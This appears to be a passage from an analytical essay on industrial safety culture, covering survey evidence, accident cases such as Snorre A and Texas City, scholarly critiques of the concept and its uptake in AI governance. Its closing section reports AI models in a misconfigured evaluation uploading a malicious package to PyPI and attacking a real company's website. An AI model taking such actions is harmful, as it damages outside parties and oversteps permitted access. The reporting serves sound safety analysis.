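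Clarke's result is encouraging because, if accidents mainly caused bad survey scores rather than the reverse, the backward-looking studies would probably show the stronger link. However, six is a small number of studies. All three teams also adjusted their figures upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for the nuclear plants.

The pooled studies found larger correlations, from 0.43 to 0.61, between safety climate and how safely employees said they behaved. These correlations need more caution because the same people usually answered both sets of questions, and someone who wants to please the company can answer both favorably.

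Studies that follow organizations over time have had mixed results. Neal and Griffin (2006) tracked work groups for five years and found that a good safety climate made people more motivated to work safely, which later affected their behaviour. Safe behaviour predicted fewer accidents in the following year, but climate did not predict accidents directly. Mearns and others (2003) found correlations in the expected direction on offshore oil and gas installations, but with a sample of only 13, none was statistically significant.

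Nearly all of this research counts injuries to workers, such as falls and crushed fingers, because they are common enough to count. Injury counts may be a poor guide to the risk of explosions and meltdowns, which have different causes. A handrail, for example, prevents falls but doesn't fix a badly sealed well. Skogdalen (2011), in a thesis at the University of Stavanger, recalls that BP officials visited the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on 20 April 2010 to praise seven years without personnel injuries. The rig exploded that day and 11 workers died.

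The American nuclear survey suggests the same. Staff injuries were the only measure the overall score did not predict in either year, although the 2011 correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. If the findings of the pooled studies applied directly to nuclear plants, the correlation with injuries should have been one of the stronger ones.

Norwegian offshore workers rated their safety culture worse in a 2017 survey, according to *RNNP*, a study by Havtil, the country's offshore safety regulator. Serious injuries had increased, as the pooled studies would suggest, but the indicators of major accident risk had improved. In follow-up interviews, more employees worried that recent reorganizations had had unintended effects on safety. They may have noticed a danger before it showed up in the indicators, or they may have been reacting to the reorganizations themselves, and there is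 no way to tell which from the survey alone.

### Good scores before an accident

In 2003, researchers surveyed the safety culture on Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform. The platform came close to disaster on 28 November 2004. Antonsen (2009), in *Assessing safety culture*, compared the survey with two investigations of the incident. According to Le Coze, in *How safety culture can make us think*, the survey results had been rather good and were at odds with the investigators' findings.

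The crew had been pulling tubing out of a damaged well to reuse it, and the movement sucked gas up the well. Lindberg's account for the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, *Blowout on Snorre A*, describes how the gas escaped through the seabed until the water under the platform appeared to boil. A spark could have set the platform on fire. Helicopters took most of the 216 people off, and 35 stayed to pump heavy mud into the well, which stopped the gas the next morning. The regulator wrote that "only chance and favourable circumstances" had prevented a major accident.

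The investigators looked well beyond the drilling crew. The regulator found that people had failed to follow the company's own procedures and had not properly understood or assessed the risks, and that managers had been too little involved. The operating company, Statoil, reached a similar view. Its *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005), published under the company's later name, Equinor, reports weaknesses in organization, management, systems and work processes. A safety culture survey is supposed to detect much the same problems.

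The survey might have missed them for at least two reasons. The first is that some of the practices that failed may have been new. The dates put the blowout at least 11 months after the survey, although Le Coze describes the gap as only weeks or months, and Statoil had taken over the platform in 2003. However, the platform's chief safety delegate blamed long-standing habits and two previous owners as well as Statoil, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

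The second is that the survey may have covered the wrong people. Of the 28 breaches that investigators identified, 21 occurred on land, where engineers planned the work, and only seven on the platform. Workers offshore could have answered honestly that their colleagues took safety seriously. The regulator praised the commitment of those who stayed to fight the blowout. An article in World Oil (2008), a trade magazine, attributes the loss of control to a company culture of improving business performance, and the recovery to the crew's imagination. It also notes that the crew broke several safety rules to save the platform.

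A Dutch study repeated Antonsen's comparison with a much shorter gap between survey and incident. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker surveyed a helicopter squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force in September 2013, as they report in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (2022). In October, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. The survey asked people to choose among descriptions of their workplace that corresponded to five stages, from "pathological" to "generative", the most mature. Many chose descriptions of a mature culture in which the squadron trusted crews to break rules for safety reasons.

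The accident investigators were more critical of such freedom. The crew had refused a parking place they thought unsafe and carried on without the ground guide, who had walked off annoyed. Both pilots saw the light post, but neither mentioned it to the rest of the crew. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues concluded that the assessment had predicted the reverse of what happened, because it scored as strengths some of the habits the investigators blamed.

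The paper's title overstates what one accident and 31 completed questionnaires from a squadron of 76 can show. The researchers also had to judge which survey item matched each of the investigators' findings. For instance, they counted a statement that employees should know the regulations as evidence about the squadron's attitude to breaking rules, though it describes what the air force expected rather than what anyone did. And investigators who start from a damaged helicopter will find more faults than a survey on an ordinary day.

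Neither study can measure how well surveys predict accidents, because the researchers in each chose a case where an accident had happened. Suppose 90 platforms score well and have a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, while ten score badly and have a 5 per cent chance. Over ten years, one would expect nine accidents on the platforms with good scores and five on those with bad scores. Most accidents would follow a good survey, even though a bad score meant five times the risk. Antonsen's case still shows that a good score does not prove a plant is safe.

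### Too few accidents to count

Severe accidents are too rare for researchers to test whether nuclear plants' safety culture survey scores predict them. If reactors had on average a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident each year, the 95 American reactors would together have about one a century. If half of them had weak safety cultures that doubled their risk compared with the others, researchers would need about 70 accidents, or about 7,000 years of data, for a good chance of detecting the difference.

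Researchers therefore study shutdowns, inspection findings and other small events, and assume that these are related to the risk of large ones. The assumption is reasonable up to a point, because Three Mile Island began with small faults of this kind, and a plant with fewer of them gives its staff fewer chances to mishandle one. But the NRC's indicators looked good at Davis-Besse while acid was corroding a hole in the reactor lid, so even a survey that predicted those indicators perfectly would not have revealed the damage.

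### Whether programmes to improve the culture work

Even if weak cultures cause accidents, companies may not know how to change them. A plant may get good results in staff surveys because it has competent managers and enough money for repairs, and a campaign to encourage a questioning attitude would provide neither. Cole and colleagues found that most studies of safety culture and performance either did not describe any attempt to improve the culture or did not measure the attempt's effect. In their review for the NRC, Branch and Olson called for more attention to how organizations create and strengthen a safety culture.

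One of the larger attempts to follow an organization through such a programme took place on Norway's railways. In 2009 the rail safety regulator gave the national rail administration a three-year authorization on condition that it improve its safety management and culture. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, describes how the consultancy Det Norske Veritas assessed the administration, monitored the changes and assessed it again a year and a half later. The corrective measures had some of the same faults they were meant to correct. The assessors also concluded that questionnaires were not enough on their own. However, a second assessment of culture does not show whether there were fewer accidents.

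A before-and-after comparison can also mislead. Companies often start a programme after an unusually bad year, and the next year is likely to be better anyway. New managers, new equipment and closer inspection also tend to coincide with the programme. The long fall in emergency shutdowns at American plants cannot settle the question either, because INPO evaluates all of them on safety culture, so there is no comparison group.

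Repeating the same survey would help, but Kvalheim (2017), in a presentation on the Norwegian offshore industry, noted that few studies had tested identical measures of safety climate over long periods. Kvalheim also described a survey that researchers had run four times in seven years. The National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*, a guide for the American offshore industry, recommends regular assessment and regards the results as promising early indicators of trouble.

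A company with a dozen reactors could run a better test by starting a new safety culture programme at six of them, chosen at random, and at the other six two years later. During those two years, it could compare overdue repairs, repeat faults and unplanned shutdowns between the two groups. Twelve reactors would show only a large effect, so several companies would probably have to take part. No nuclear company appears to have published such a trial.

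## Objections that the concept is vague, circular or blames workers

Hardly anyone who studies accidents denies that an organization's habits and beliefs affect its safety, but scholars disagree about whether the phrase "safety culture" helps explain how. Some would be content with a clearer definition, while Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written books on several industrial disasters, would banish the phrase from the English language.

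### No agreed meaning

In 1998 Cox and Flin asked in the title of an article whether safety culture was a "philosopher's stone or man of straw". Two years later Guldenmund reviewed the research and found that studies differed in the number and content of the variables they used to describe a safety culture. *The constitution and effects of safety culture as an object* (Henriqson, Schuler and colleagues, 2014) mentions a review of 27 studies, only eight of which defined the term. The safety consultant Dominic Cooper puts the number of definitions at more than 50 in a chapter of *Safety Cultures, Safety Models*, edited by Gilbert, Journé and colleagues (2018).

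Most definitions of safety culture refer to how people think or behave in relation to safety, so the number of definitions makes the disagreement look worse than it is. A deeper confusion is whether every organization has a safety culture, good or bad, or only the good ones do. Hopkins, in the same book, points out that if a safety culture is one that makes safety an overriding priority, as in INSAG-4, then very few companies have one and a "bad safety culture" is a contradiction. Most people who use the term assume instead that every organization has one. INSAG used the term both ways in 1992, when it blamed Chernobyl on "deficient safety culture" and called one episode a sign of "an absence of safety culture".

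One reply is that people can make good use of a term without agreeing on what it means. EDF, which runs France's nuclear plants, learned this after a team it set up in 2014 divided safety culture into six themes, about thirty sub-themes and about a hundred items. The scheme was too detailed to suit every profession and was hard to manage. EDF's plants therefore also hold meetings where staff use a simple picture to discuss what safety culture means in their own work, and control-room staff and maintenance technicians explain their risks to each other. In Gilbert and colleagues, EDF's representative calls safety culture a "boundary object", a sociological term for something that several groups can share even though each understands it differently.

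This argument supports using the concept in meetings, where a technician and a shift leader can discover without a definition that each has been relying on the other to check a valve. The argument does not help a regulator who has to compare two plants or justify a penalty, as the NRC's staff found when they had to choose among 23 labels.

Cooper instead thinks that academics lost sight of the concept's purpose, which is to prevent disasters and serious injuries, while they argued over theory. He compared academic research with public inquiries into industrial disasters and found the same six important factors in both: management and supervision, safety systems, the handling of risk, work pressure, competence, and procedures. The list is sensible and a company could act on it, but a good safety manager who had never heard of safety culture might well have written the same one, so it is unclear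 what the word "culture" adds.

### Explaining the accident by the accident

An investigator finds that a plant overlooked a serious fault and concludes that its safety culture was weak. The report then cites the weak safety culture as the reason the plant overlooked the fault. This adds no information, although it sounds like an explanation.

In *Taming Prometheus*, a 2009 literature review, Silbey traces the problem to the nature of safety, which people recognise mainly by the absence of accidents. A safety culture is therefore "observable only when it ceases to exist". Guldenmund calls the concept a "God-of-the-gaps" that people use when they cannot otherwise explain why others behave safely or unsafely.

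INSAG-4's wording contributes to the circularity because it makes every neglected safety issue a lapse in safety culture by definition. The lapse therefore cannot be the cause of the neglect, since the two are the same thing.

Silbey finds a similar habit in research on "high-reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which handle dangerous technology with few failures. Researchers listed the features they thought made these organizations safe. When an organization with those features turned out not to be safe, they blamed poor management or changed the criteria, so no accident could refute the theory. They first ruled out learning by trial and error, for example, but later counted it as a strength.

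Investigators can break the circle if they meet three conditions:

- They say in advance what would count as a sign of a weak culture.
- They use evidence from before the accident, or from people who did not know about it.
- They look for the same signs at similar plants that had no accident.

Accident inquiries often meet the second condition. At Davis-Besse, for example, the postponed work on the reactor lid was on record before anyone found the hole. Inquiries rarely meet the third condition, so a reader cannot tell how many other plants were postponing similar work without harm.

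A fairer test would give assessors the records of ten similar plants, one of which later had a serious accident, with the names and everything written after the accident removed. The assessors would then pick out the plant with the weakest safety culture. Someone who guessed would have a one in ten chance of picking the plant that had the accident. If researchers repeated the test for five accidents, the chance of guessing at least three correctly would be less than 1 per cent, so a score that high would be unlikely to be luck. The assessors might not succeed, given how badly the NRC misjudged Davis-Besse.

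Cooper offers two cases that come closer to independent evidence. In 2007 ExxonMobil's drillers in the Gulf of Mexico asked to stop drilling a well at 30,000 feet, 2,000 feet short of its target, because they thought continuing was too dangerous. The company had spent $180 million, and there might have been more than a billion barrels of oil below. The chief executive sided with the drillers. Cooper contrasts this with the Deepwater Horizon rig, where he says managers ignored similar concerns. An outsider can judge how a company treats such a request without knowing what happened next. But Cooper chose both cases knowing how they ended, and nobody knows whether the ExxonMobil well would have blown out.

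The charge of circularity seriously weakens many accident reports, but it applies much less to research that measures safety culture first and safety performance later. For instance, the American survey of nuclear plants was not circular when researchers compared its results with the following year's performance.

### Whether managers can create a culture

Two years before INSAG-4 appeared, Turner, Pidgeon and Blockley warned that managers cannot have a culture "bolted on" to an organization or introduce one as a set of practices after a weekend course. Turner had been studying disasters since the 1970s. According to Le Coze, the three had noticed the growing market for management consultants who promised companies a better culture. They still saw some use in the idea, and wanted to know what made a safety culture good and how managers could improve the one they had.

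Guldenmund explains why managers cannot simply add a culture to an organisation. A culture develops wherever people live and work together, because they need a common understanding of what is going on. They each try to make sense of a situation, compare their views, settle on a way of working, turn it into a rule or a habit, and teach it to newcomers. Suppose technicians find that a certain alarm is nearly always false. They mention it to each other, begin to silence it without checking, and show new colleagues how. No manager chose this practice, and a poster about questioning attitudes is unlikely to change it. Guldenmund does think managers can influence each step, for instance by getting the technicians to discuss the alarm with the engineers who installed it.

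Silbey is more pessimistic. She divides writing on safety culture into three groups. The first treats culture as attitudes that cause behaviour, and the second as something managers can engineer through the design of the organization. The third, which she favours, treats it as the shared meanings through which people understand their work and which they keep changing as they work. On this view, culture is the context in which people make sense of events rather than their cause, so nobody can reliably use it to prevent accidents.

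Hopkins thinks the two sides confuse what a culture is with where it came from. He keeps the familiar definition, "the way we do things around here", and treats the origin of each practice as a question of fact. If workers on a building site wear hard hats but ignore the rule about safety harnesses, managers probably established the first practice and the workers the second.

His best example is a railway in the Sydney area, where trains had to arrive and leave within three minutes of the timetable. Senior managers received punctuality figures twice a day, many employees worked only on keeping trains on time, and drivers faced sanctions for running late. This created a strong culture of punctuality, but it also encouraged drivers to speed, which an inquiry found to be one of the causes of a fatal accident in 1999. The case counts against Silbey's view that a culture cannot be engineered,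 since managers had engineered this one. But it supports her doubt about controlling the results, because managers had not asked drivers to speed.

Hopkins also describes a South Korean shipyard building vessels for Shell. Fatal accidents were common in Korean yards, so Shell supervised the work closely and insisted that the yard dismiss managers when workers died. Hopkins reports dramatic improvements but gives no figures. He contrasts the case with consultants' claims that changing a culture takes five to seven years. Although a yard can hardly hide a death, the policy may lead managers who fear for their jobs to hide near misses that could have warned others.

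Both examples concern what people do. Beliefs are harder to change, though Hopkins expects them to follow behaviour, as they did when governments made drivers wear seat belts. Cooper reviewed 30 years of research and found that the link between attitudes and actual safety performance was weak or non-existent. He advises companies to spend at least 80 per cent of their effort on management systems and behaviour. Cooper sells such advice and his own firm published the review, but his conclusion is awkward for others in his trade who sell campaigns to change attitudes. It also makes the practical dispute smaller, because a company can follow his advice without deciding what a culture is. It will mostly repair its procedures, train its supervisors and ease the pressure to produce.

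### Who gets the blame

Silbey argues that talk about culture often makes the people with the least authority responsible for accidents. In her account, regulation, insurance, trade unions and the courts spread the cost of industrial accidents from the nineteenth century onwards and gave companies reasons to prevent them. Governments weakened these arrangements from the 1980s, and talk of safety culture became popular soon afterwards. She counted more than 2,250 articles that used the term between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the decade before. She says that the weakening of these arrangements and the popularity of safety culture both reflect a belief that individuals should answer for risks, but she does not say that one caused the other. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because almost any management phrase that became popular after 1980 would fit the same pattern.

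Her cases are more persuasive. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. A spokesman for American chemical manufacturers pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later, a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident. Inspectors who had earlier found that plant in good order now cited hundreds of long-standing violations. The spokesman had used the term to blame a foreign workforce for a problem his own country shared.

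His remark appeared in an American newspaper almost two years before INSAG-1, so INSAG was not the first to use the phrase "safety culture", although it may have arrived at it independently.

Another of Silbey's examples is weaker. After 35 people died in a train collision near Clapham Junction in London in 1988, a judge recommended better recruitment and training and an end to excessive overtime. Managers decide whom to hire, how to train them and how much overtime they work, but Silbey objects that the judge concentrated on the workers.

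The responses to the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City show that people can use the term to blame either workers or management. The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP named workers' fatigue as one of the root causes. An independent panel traced the fatigue to the company's reliance on routine overtime instead of hiring more people, found that BP had underfunded its American plants, and held the corporate board responsible for safety. The panel's report used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times in about 150 pages. Silbey describes all this herself, and it is the best answer to her objection, because the panel relied on the concept and still blamed the people at the top.

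Between its two accounts of Chernobyl, INSAG widened its criticism beyond the control room because of technical records and the work of Soviet investigators, not because of further thought about culture. The concept had not led INSAG to ask in 1986 whether anyone had known about the problem with the control rods. The term can therefore be used without blaming workers, but it does not prevent that blame. INSAG first applied it to workers, when the designers still controlled most of the evidence.

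That imbalance is a matter of power, and the sociologist Charles Perrow, quoted by Le Coze, thought that "we miss a great deal when we substitute power with culture". "Deficient safety culture" is a mild way to describe designers who could leave a dangerous fault uncorrected for years without consequences. Antonsen, who studied the Norwegian platform, wants researchers to examine culture and power together. Turner, Pidgeon and Blockley had already warned in 1989 that people in powerful positions may reinforce their own mistaken views and stifle criticism. INSAG-4 calls for an independent regulator and a route of appeal, but it seldom treats managers and workers as having different interests.

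Those interests affect who is heard. Silbey notes that people low in an organization often have critical information but cannot persuade their superiors to believe it. If she is right, a course on questioning attitudes will achieve less than a union, a court or a regulator that can make managers listen. There is some evidence that programmes can even make matters worse. Henriqson and colleagues cite Collinson's (1999) study of North Sea oil installations, where the company officially favoured open communication but included safety in staff appraisals. Supervisors often responded by blaming and penalising individuals, and the incentives discouraged people from reporting accidents.

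### Where the technology goes

Carl Rollenhagen warned in 2010 that concentrating on culture can also distract people from equipment. In 2014 he and Teemu Reiman asked whether the concept helps or hinders thinking about whole systems. They argued that it only appears to cover the whole system, because its users start from people and organizations and have never properly combined it with the principles engineers use to make equipment safe.

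Good design can protect people even when an organization is not especially careful. In January 1968 an American bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule, Greenland. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered radioactive debris, but there was no nuclear explosion, because the designers had made the weapons to withstand the heat and pressure of a crash. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose research Silbey summarises, found that other precautions in the American nuclear forces had failed repeatedly and that commanders had not learned from earlier incidents. At Chernobyl the design itself was unsafe, and better attitudes on the night shift would not have corrected the flaw in the control rods.

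Defenders can reply that designers have a safety culture too, and that someone had to care enough to make the bombs withstand a crash. INSAG took this view from 1991. The reply is fair, but if safety culture includes every good or bad decision that anyone made about a reactor, an engineer would learn more from a drawing of the rods, because the concept would no longer identify one cause among others.

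Perrow went further, arguing that some technologies will have accidents however hard their staff try, because many parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee and one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. On this view, talk of safety culture reassures the public that companies can manage a technology that society might do better to use less or give up. Whether nuclear power is such a technology is a separate dispute, which surveys of attitudes cannot settle.

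### The case for dropping the term

Hopkins argued for abandoning the term "safety culture" in his 2016 book *Quiet Outrage* and again in Gilbert and colleagues' book. Part of his argument is grammatical. In "workplace culture" or "aviation culture", the first word identifies whose culture it is. In "safety culture" it names a quality, so the phrase could mean either a culture that values safety or whatever a group thinks about safety. He suspects that this problem is specific to English, because French and Spanish speakers say "culture of safety". But four French companies, including EDF, complained in Gilbert and colleagues' book of a confusing "safety cloud" of concepts and tools.

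Before the explosion at Texas City, workers followed procedures when they found it convenient, and investigators called this a culture of "casual compliance". Hopkins thinks the phrase is useful as a description because it brings together many small facts that might otherwise seem unrelated. Investigators can then look for causes, such as bonuses, a lack of supervision or badly written procedures. If they instead name the culture as the root cause, they stop too early, and readers will tend to blame the people in it.

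He recommends that people speak of an organization's culture and its effects on safety, always specify which group they mean, and ask what priority the organization gives to safety or how it manages risk in practice. This advice improves most sentences that contain the term. For example, "Deficient safety culture in the design organization" becomes "the designers told the plants about the fault, promised to correct it and did not", a statement of who did what that a reader can check.

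But two of his suggested substitutes, "mindful organizations" and "a generative culture", are no clearer than the phrase they would replace. Abandoning the term would also be difficult now that it is in European law and the IAEA's requirements. People who must use the term can still follow his rule of naming the group and the practice each time.

People who use the concept in industry tend to be impatient with these objections. Patrick Hudson, who helped a multinational company introduce a safety culture programme, wrote in 2007 that academics' fine distinctions were "too fragile to base a system on". He promoted the kind of five-stage ladder that the Dutch researchers tried on a helicopter squadron. Guldenmund accepts that such ladders lack a proper scientific basis, but thinks that provocative labels such as "pathological" can start a useful discussion among employees. An outsider who uses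 the ladder to grade companies gets little of that benefit.

Hudson's test of an approach is whether it works. This is a good test, but those who sell such programmes have seldom applied it to them. The NRC's staff did somewhat better with the internal review they cited in 2025. Even if the review cannot show why plants declined, it suggests that inspectors can get useful warning from safety culture themes without first agreeing on what a culture is.

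### Why the term survives its critics

Henriqson and colleagues ask how safety culture became something that people study and control, rather than whether it is real. They borrow their method from Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who examined how institutions use knowledge to govern people. In their account, the concept depended on both a body of research on organizational culture and a series of disasters in the 1980s that governments had to explain. Researchers then identified the signs of a good safety culture, regulators put them into guidance, and researchers used the guidance to decide what to measure. A search of one database returned about 2,500 publications, only ten of them from before 1991.

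Henriqson and colleagues describe several effects of the concept. Companies assume that everyone shares the same values, so the conflict between safety and production goes unnoticed. Employees learn to watch themselves, and reporting their own mistakes is also a kind of confession. Regulators and consultants can rank whole organizations by their supposed maturity.

Evidence supports the first criticism. Richter and Koch found three distinct cultures in one company, where managers sometimes stressed production time and waste and at other times safety. The point about confession is less convincing. Any safety rule, such as wearing a radiation badge, makes people watch themselves, and a technician who reports a mistake may also get a faulty pump repaired. The comparison is a reason to care about who reads the report and what they do with it.

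Le Coze offers a more commercial explanation. Safety culture is one of many products in a market that connects consultants, academics, publishers, regulators and companies. It gives managers a feeling of control and a way to show that they care, and a consultant can sell much the same version to a railway and a refinery. A five-step ladder is easy to show on a slide, whereas an ethnographer who spends months watching people work produces slower, more complicated findings and has fewer customers. Critics are part of this market too, including Hopkins, who has advised multinational companies and whose books are the basis for training videos sold by a firm.

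The fact that people earn money from safety culture does not make the concept false, but it does make its popularity poor evidence that it works. That evidence is even weaker where regulators require safety culture, as Norway's has done for the petroleum industry, because a company must then have something to show the inspector whether or not it has made anyone safer.

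## Safety culture in AI safety discussion

By 2023, people worried about the risks of AI had begun to ask whether the companies building it had a safety culture. They meant different things by the phrase, which some took from American nuclear documents, others took from the space programme or corporate risk management, and some used as ordinary English. The practices that developed around the concept in nuclear power, such as peer review and resident inspectors, have spread to AI more slowly than the phrase has.

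### How the phrase reached AI

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, count accidents inside AI companies among the main ways AI could cause a catastrophe. One of their examples is a mistake at OpenAI. Researchers were training a model to write uplifting text when they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, the number that measures how well a model is doing during training. Nobody stopped the training overnight, and the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text.

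Their idea of safety culture comes mostly from nuclear sources. They take the "questioning attitude" from the NRC's 2011 policy statement, and other traits, such as leaders' commitment to safety, from an American report on the lessons of Fukushima. They cite INSAG-7 on Chernobyl but do not cite INSAG-4 on safety culture. Their description is looser than INSAG's. They say people with a strong safety culture treat safety as "a key objective rather than a constraint on their work". They also recommend a "security mindset", imagining how an attacker would make a system fail. This is a sensible addition because many people deliberately try to make AI models misbehave.

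They are less careful with Chernobyl itself. They use it to show that a catastrophe can happen without outside pressure, because the plant belonged to the state, and they blame an "inadequately prepared night shift crew". But the report they cite includes the Soviet commission's finding that incentives pushed staff to choose production over safety. They do mention the reactor's design flaws later, and suggest that a questioning attitude during the test might have prevented the explosion. It might have if the staff had called off the test early enough, but nobody had told them how dangerous the control rods could be. AI safety discussion has therefore adopted some of INSAG's mistaken first account of the accident along with the term "safety culture".

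Hendrycks and colleagues also cite *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), in which David Manheim explains why AI companies would find such a culture hard to create. Safety cultures usually depend on agreement about what could go wrong, which AI researchers lack. People also take more care when they are in danger themselves, as pilots are, whereas most of the harm from AI would fall on others or come years later. Checklists and drills reinforce good habits, but they deal with known dangers and suit few of the risks that worry AI researchers. AI companies also already have a culture, which they took from universities and start-ups. Few people at universities think about the risks of their own research, and the start-ups wanted to "move fast and break things". Manheim thinks that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, could help, as could audits, although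 audits work best at companies that already care about safety.

Manheim contrasts AI companies with airlines, hospitals and nuclear operators, where he says everything stops if there is a safety problem. Nuclear operators have not always stopped, as the delayed inspection at Davis-Besse showed.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) makes the proposal closest to nuclear practice. AI developers would have to prove to a regulator that their activities are safe enough, rather than the regulator having to prove them dangerous. Part of the proof could be the company's safety culture. The paper quotes a version of the IAEA's definition and describes how the agency assesses plants. A developer might need "sufficiently high scores" from independent assessors.

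Wasil and colleagues' use of scores is the weak point. They rely on the IAEA's 2016 guide, which is meant for self-assessment and not for grading companies, and a pass mark would tempt managers to focus on raising the score instead of improving safety culture.

Other writers came to the phrase through spaceflight and submarines. *Reflections on safety*, an article by a former spacecraft engineer on the OECD's AI policy website, is about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at 1 in 100. The shuttle programme ended with two losses in 135 missions. The article's model of a good safety culture is SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that has certified submarines since 1963. One of SUBSAFE's principles is a "questioning attitude", a phrase INSAG and the NRC also use. *Frontier AI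 Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, cites NASA on safety culture, a nuclear industry page on Chernobyl, and a consultancy's guide to a five-level maturity ladder of the kind Hudson promoted.

Academic critics of safety culture have followers in AI too. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, cite Guldenmund and Silbey and repeat Silbey's warning that engineers treat culture like an operating system they can install. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model performs.) They reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself, the outcome Hendrycks and colleagues fear most. They worry more about cases such as an American healthcare model that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had spent less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been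 watching for bias.

Both groups want AI companies to have a safety culture, but they disagree about which accidents it should prevent. Nuclear plant staff don't have this disagreement because they all know they must prevent a core meltdown.

The phrase "safety culture" made the news in May 2024, when Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he led alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Goldman and Kahn's *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024) reported his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike did not define the term, but he added a complaint that an outsider could check. OpenAI had publicly promised his team 20 per cent of its computing resources, and according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, he wrote that the team had been "struggling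 for compute". INSAG-4 similarly requires enough money and people to do safety work without undue pressure.

Lawfare concluded that OpenAI apparently no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, since Leike had lost a long argument with the company's leaders about its priorities and was not a neutral witness. But he had run the team and knew what it received. OpenAI defended its safety practices, according to Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*.

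### The European code's "healthy risk culture"

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can meet these duties by following a code of practice, or they can show in some other way that they comply. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies.

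The chapter *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains a measure on culture, Measure 8.3. Companies that sign promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". They must also take steps to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk "take a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The measure does not mention nuclear power, but most of its seven example indicators have a nuclear counterpart.

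| Indicator in the code | Closest nuclear practice |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone from the top, for example by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff | INSAG-4's written safety statement and visible commitment from senior managers |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | The questioning attitude |
| Incentives and independence for risk staff discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment | INSAG-4's advice not to base bonuses on output alone, and a safety unit that reports to senior management |
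| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework | Staff surveys in self-assessments |
| Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on the reports | The American trait of identifying and resolving problems |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find | The NRC's 1996 policy on the freedom to raise concerns |
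| The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe is true | The American ban on punishing workers who report faults |

The vocabulary comes from corporate risk management. The neighbouring measures mention audit committees and a "Chief Risk Officer". A voluntary framework by the US standards institute NIST uses similar language. The part reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-4.1* calls for a "safety-first mindset" and describes the benefits of a "risk culture".

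INSAG made safety an overriding priority, at least on paper, whereas signatories of the European code promise a "balanced" approach and discourage "excessive" risk-taking, which implies that some risk-taking is acceptable. The code's wording reflects how companies behave more accurately and avoids INSAG's difficulty over trivial faults, but it offers less support to an employee who wants to delay a profitable release.

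In one respect the code is more demanding than the IAEA's requirements, which set no standard for an assessment to meet. The code's indicator is a survey finding that staff are comfortable raising concerns, but it sets no threshold. A company could present the survey as a success even if 80 per cent of staff were comfortable and the other 20 per cent worked on the most dangerous model.

A signatory also has considerable freedom in using the list. The seven indicators are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a company could plausibly rely on the easier ones, such as publishing its whistleblower policy. Measure 8.1, on responsibilities, is much more definite. It lists arrangements that count as compliance, including an executive who monitors systemic risk and does not also run research or product development. Measure 8.2 requires suitable resources, including computing power, for the people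 who manage the risk. An assessor could check a complaint like Leike's under that measure without deciding whether the company's culture is healthy.

### Putting safety before the product

The nearest thing in AI to giving safety overriding priority is a company's promise to stop development at a certain point. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, promised not to develop models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse until its security was good enough. According to Wasil and colleagues, this meant that thieves other than governments had to be unlikely to succeed in stealing the model. The promise resembles an operating limit at a reactor, except that Anthropic set the limit, judged whether it had reached it, and could change it.

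Kroll and colleagues think that decisions made in advance matter more than permission to speak. A junior pilot can overrule a senior one only if the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster. Otherwise, people argue about whether to accept the loss every time, usually with a deadline approaching.

Events at Anthropic in 2026 offer some evidence of how one company behaves. Anthropic was testing its models' ability to attack computer systems, using tests that an outside partner had built. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the partner or Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly and the connection was real. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software for programmers, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked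 a real company's website in four runs.

Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, which INSAG would have approved of. But the company interrupted tests rather than withdrawing a product, so its quick reaction is weak evidence of what it would do when a lot of revenue was at stake. The earliest incidents happened in April, and the evidence was in the transcripts for three months before the review. Since two organizations were involved, each may have assumed that the other had checked the connection.

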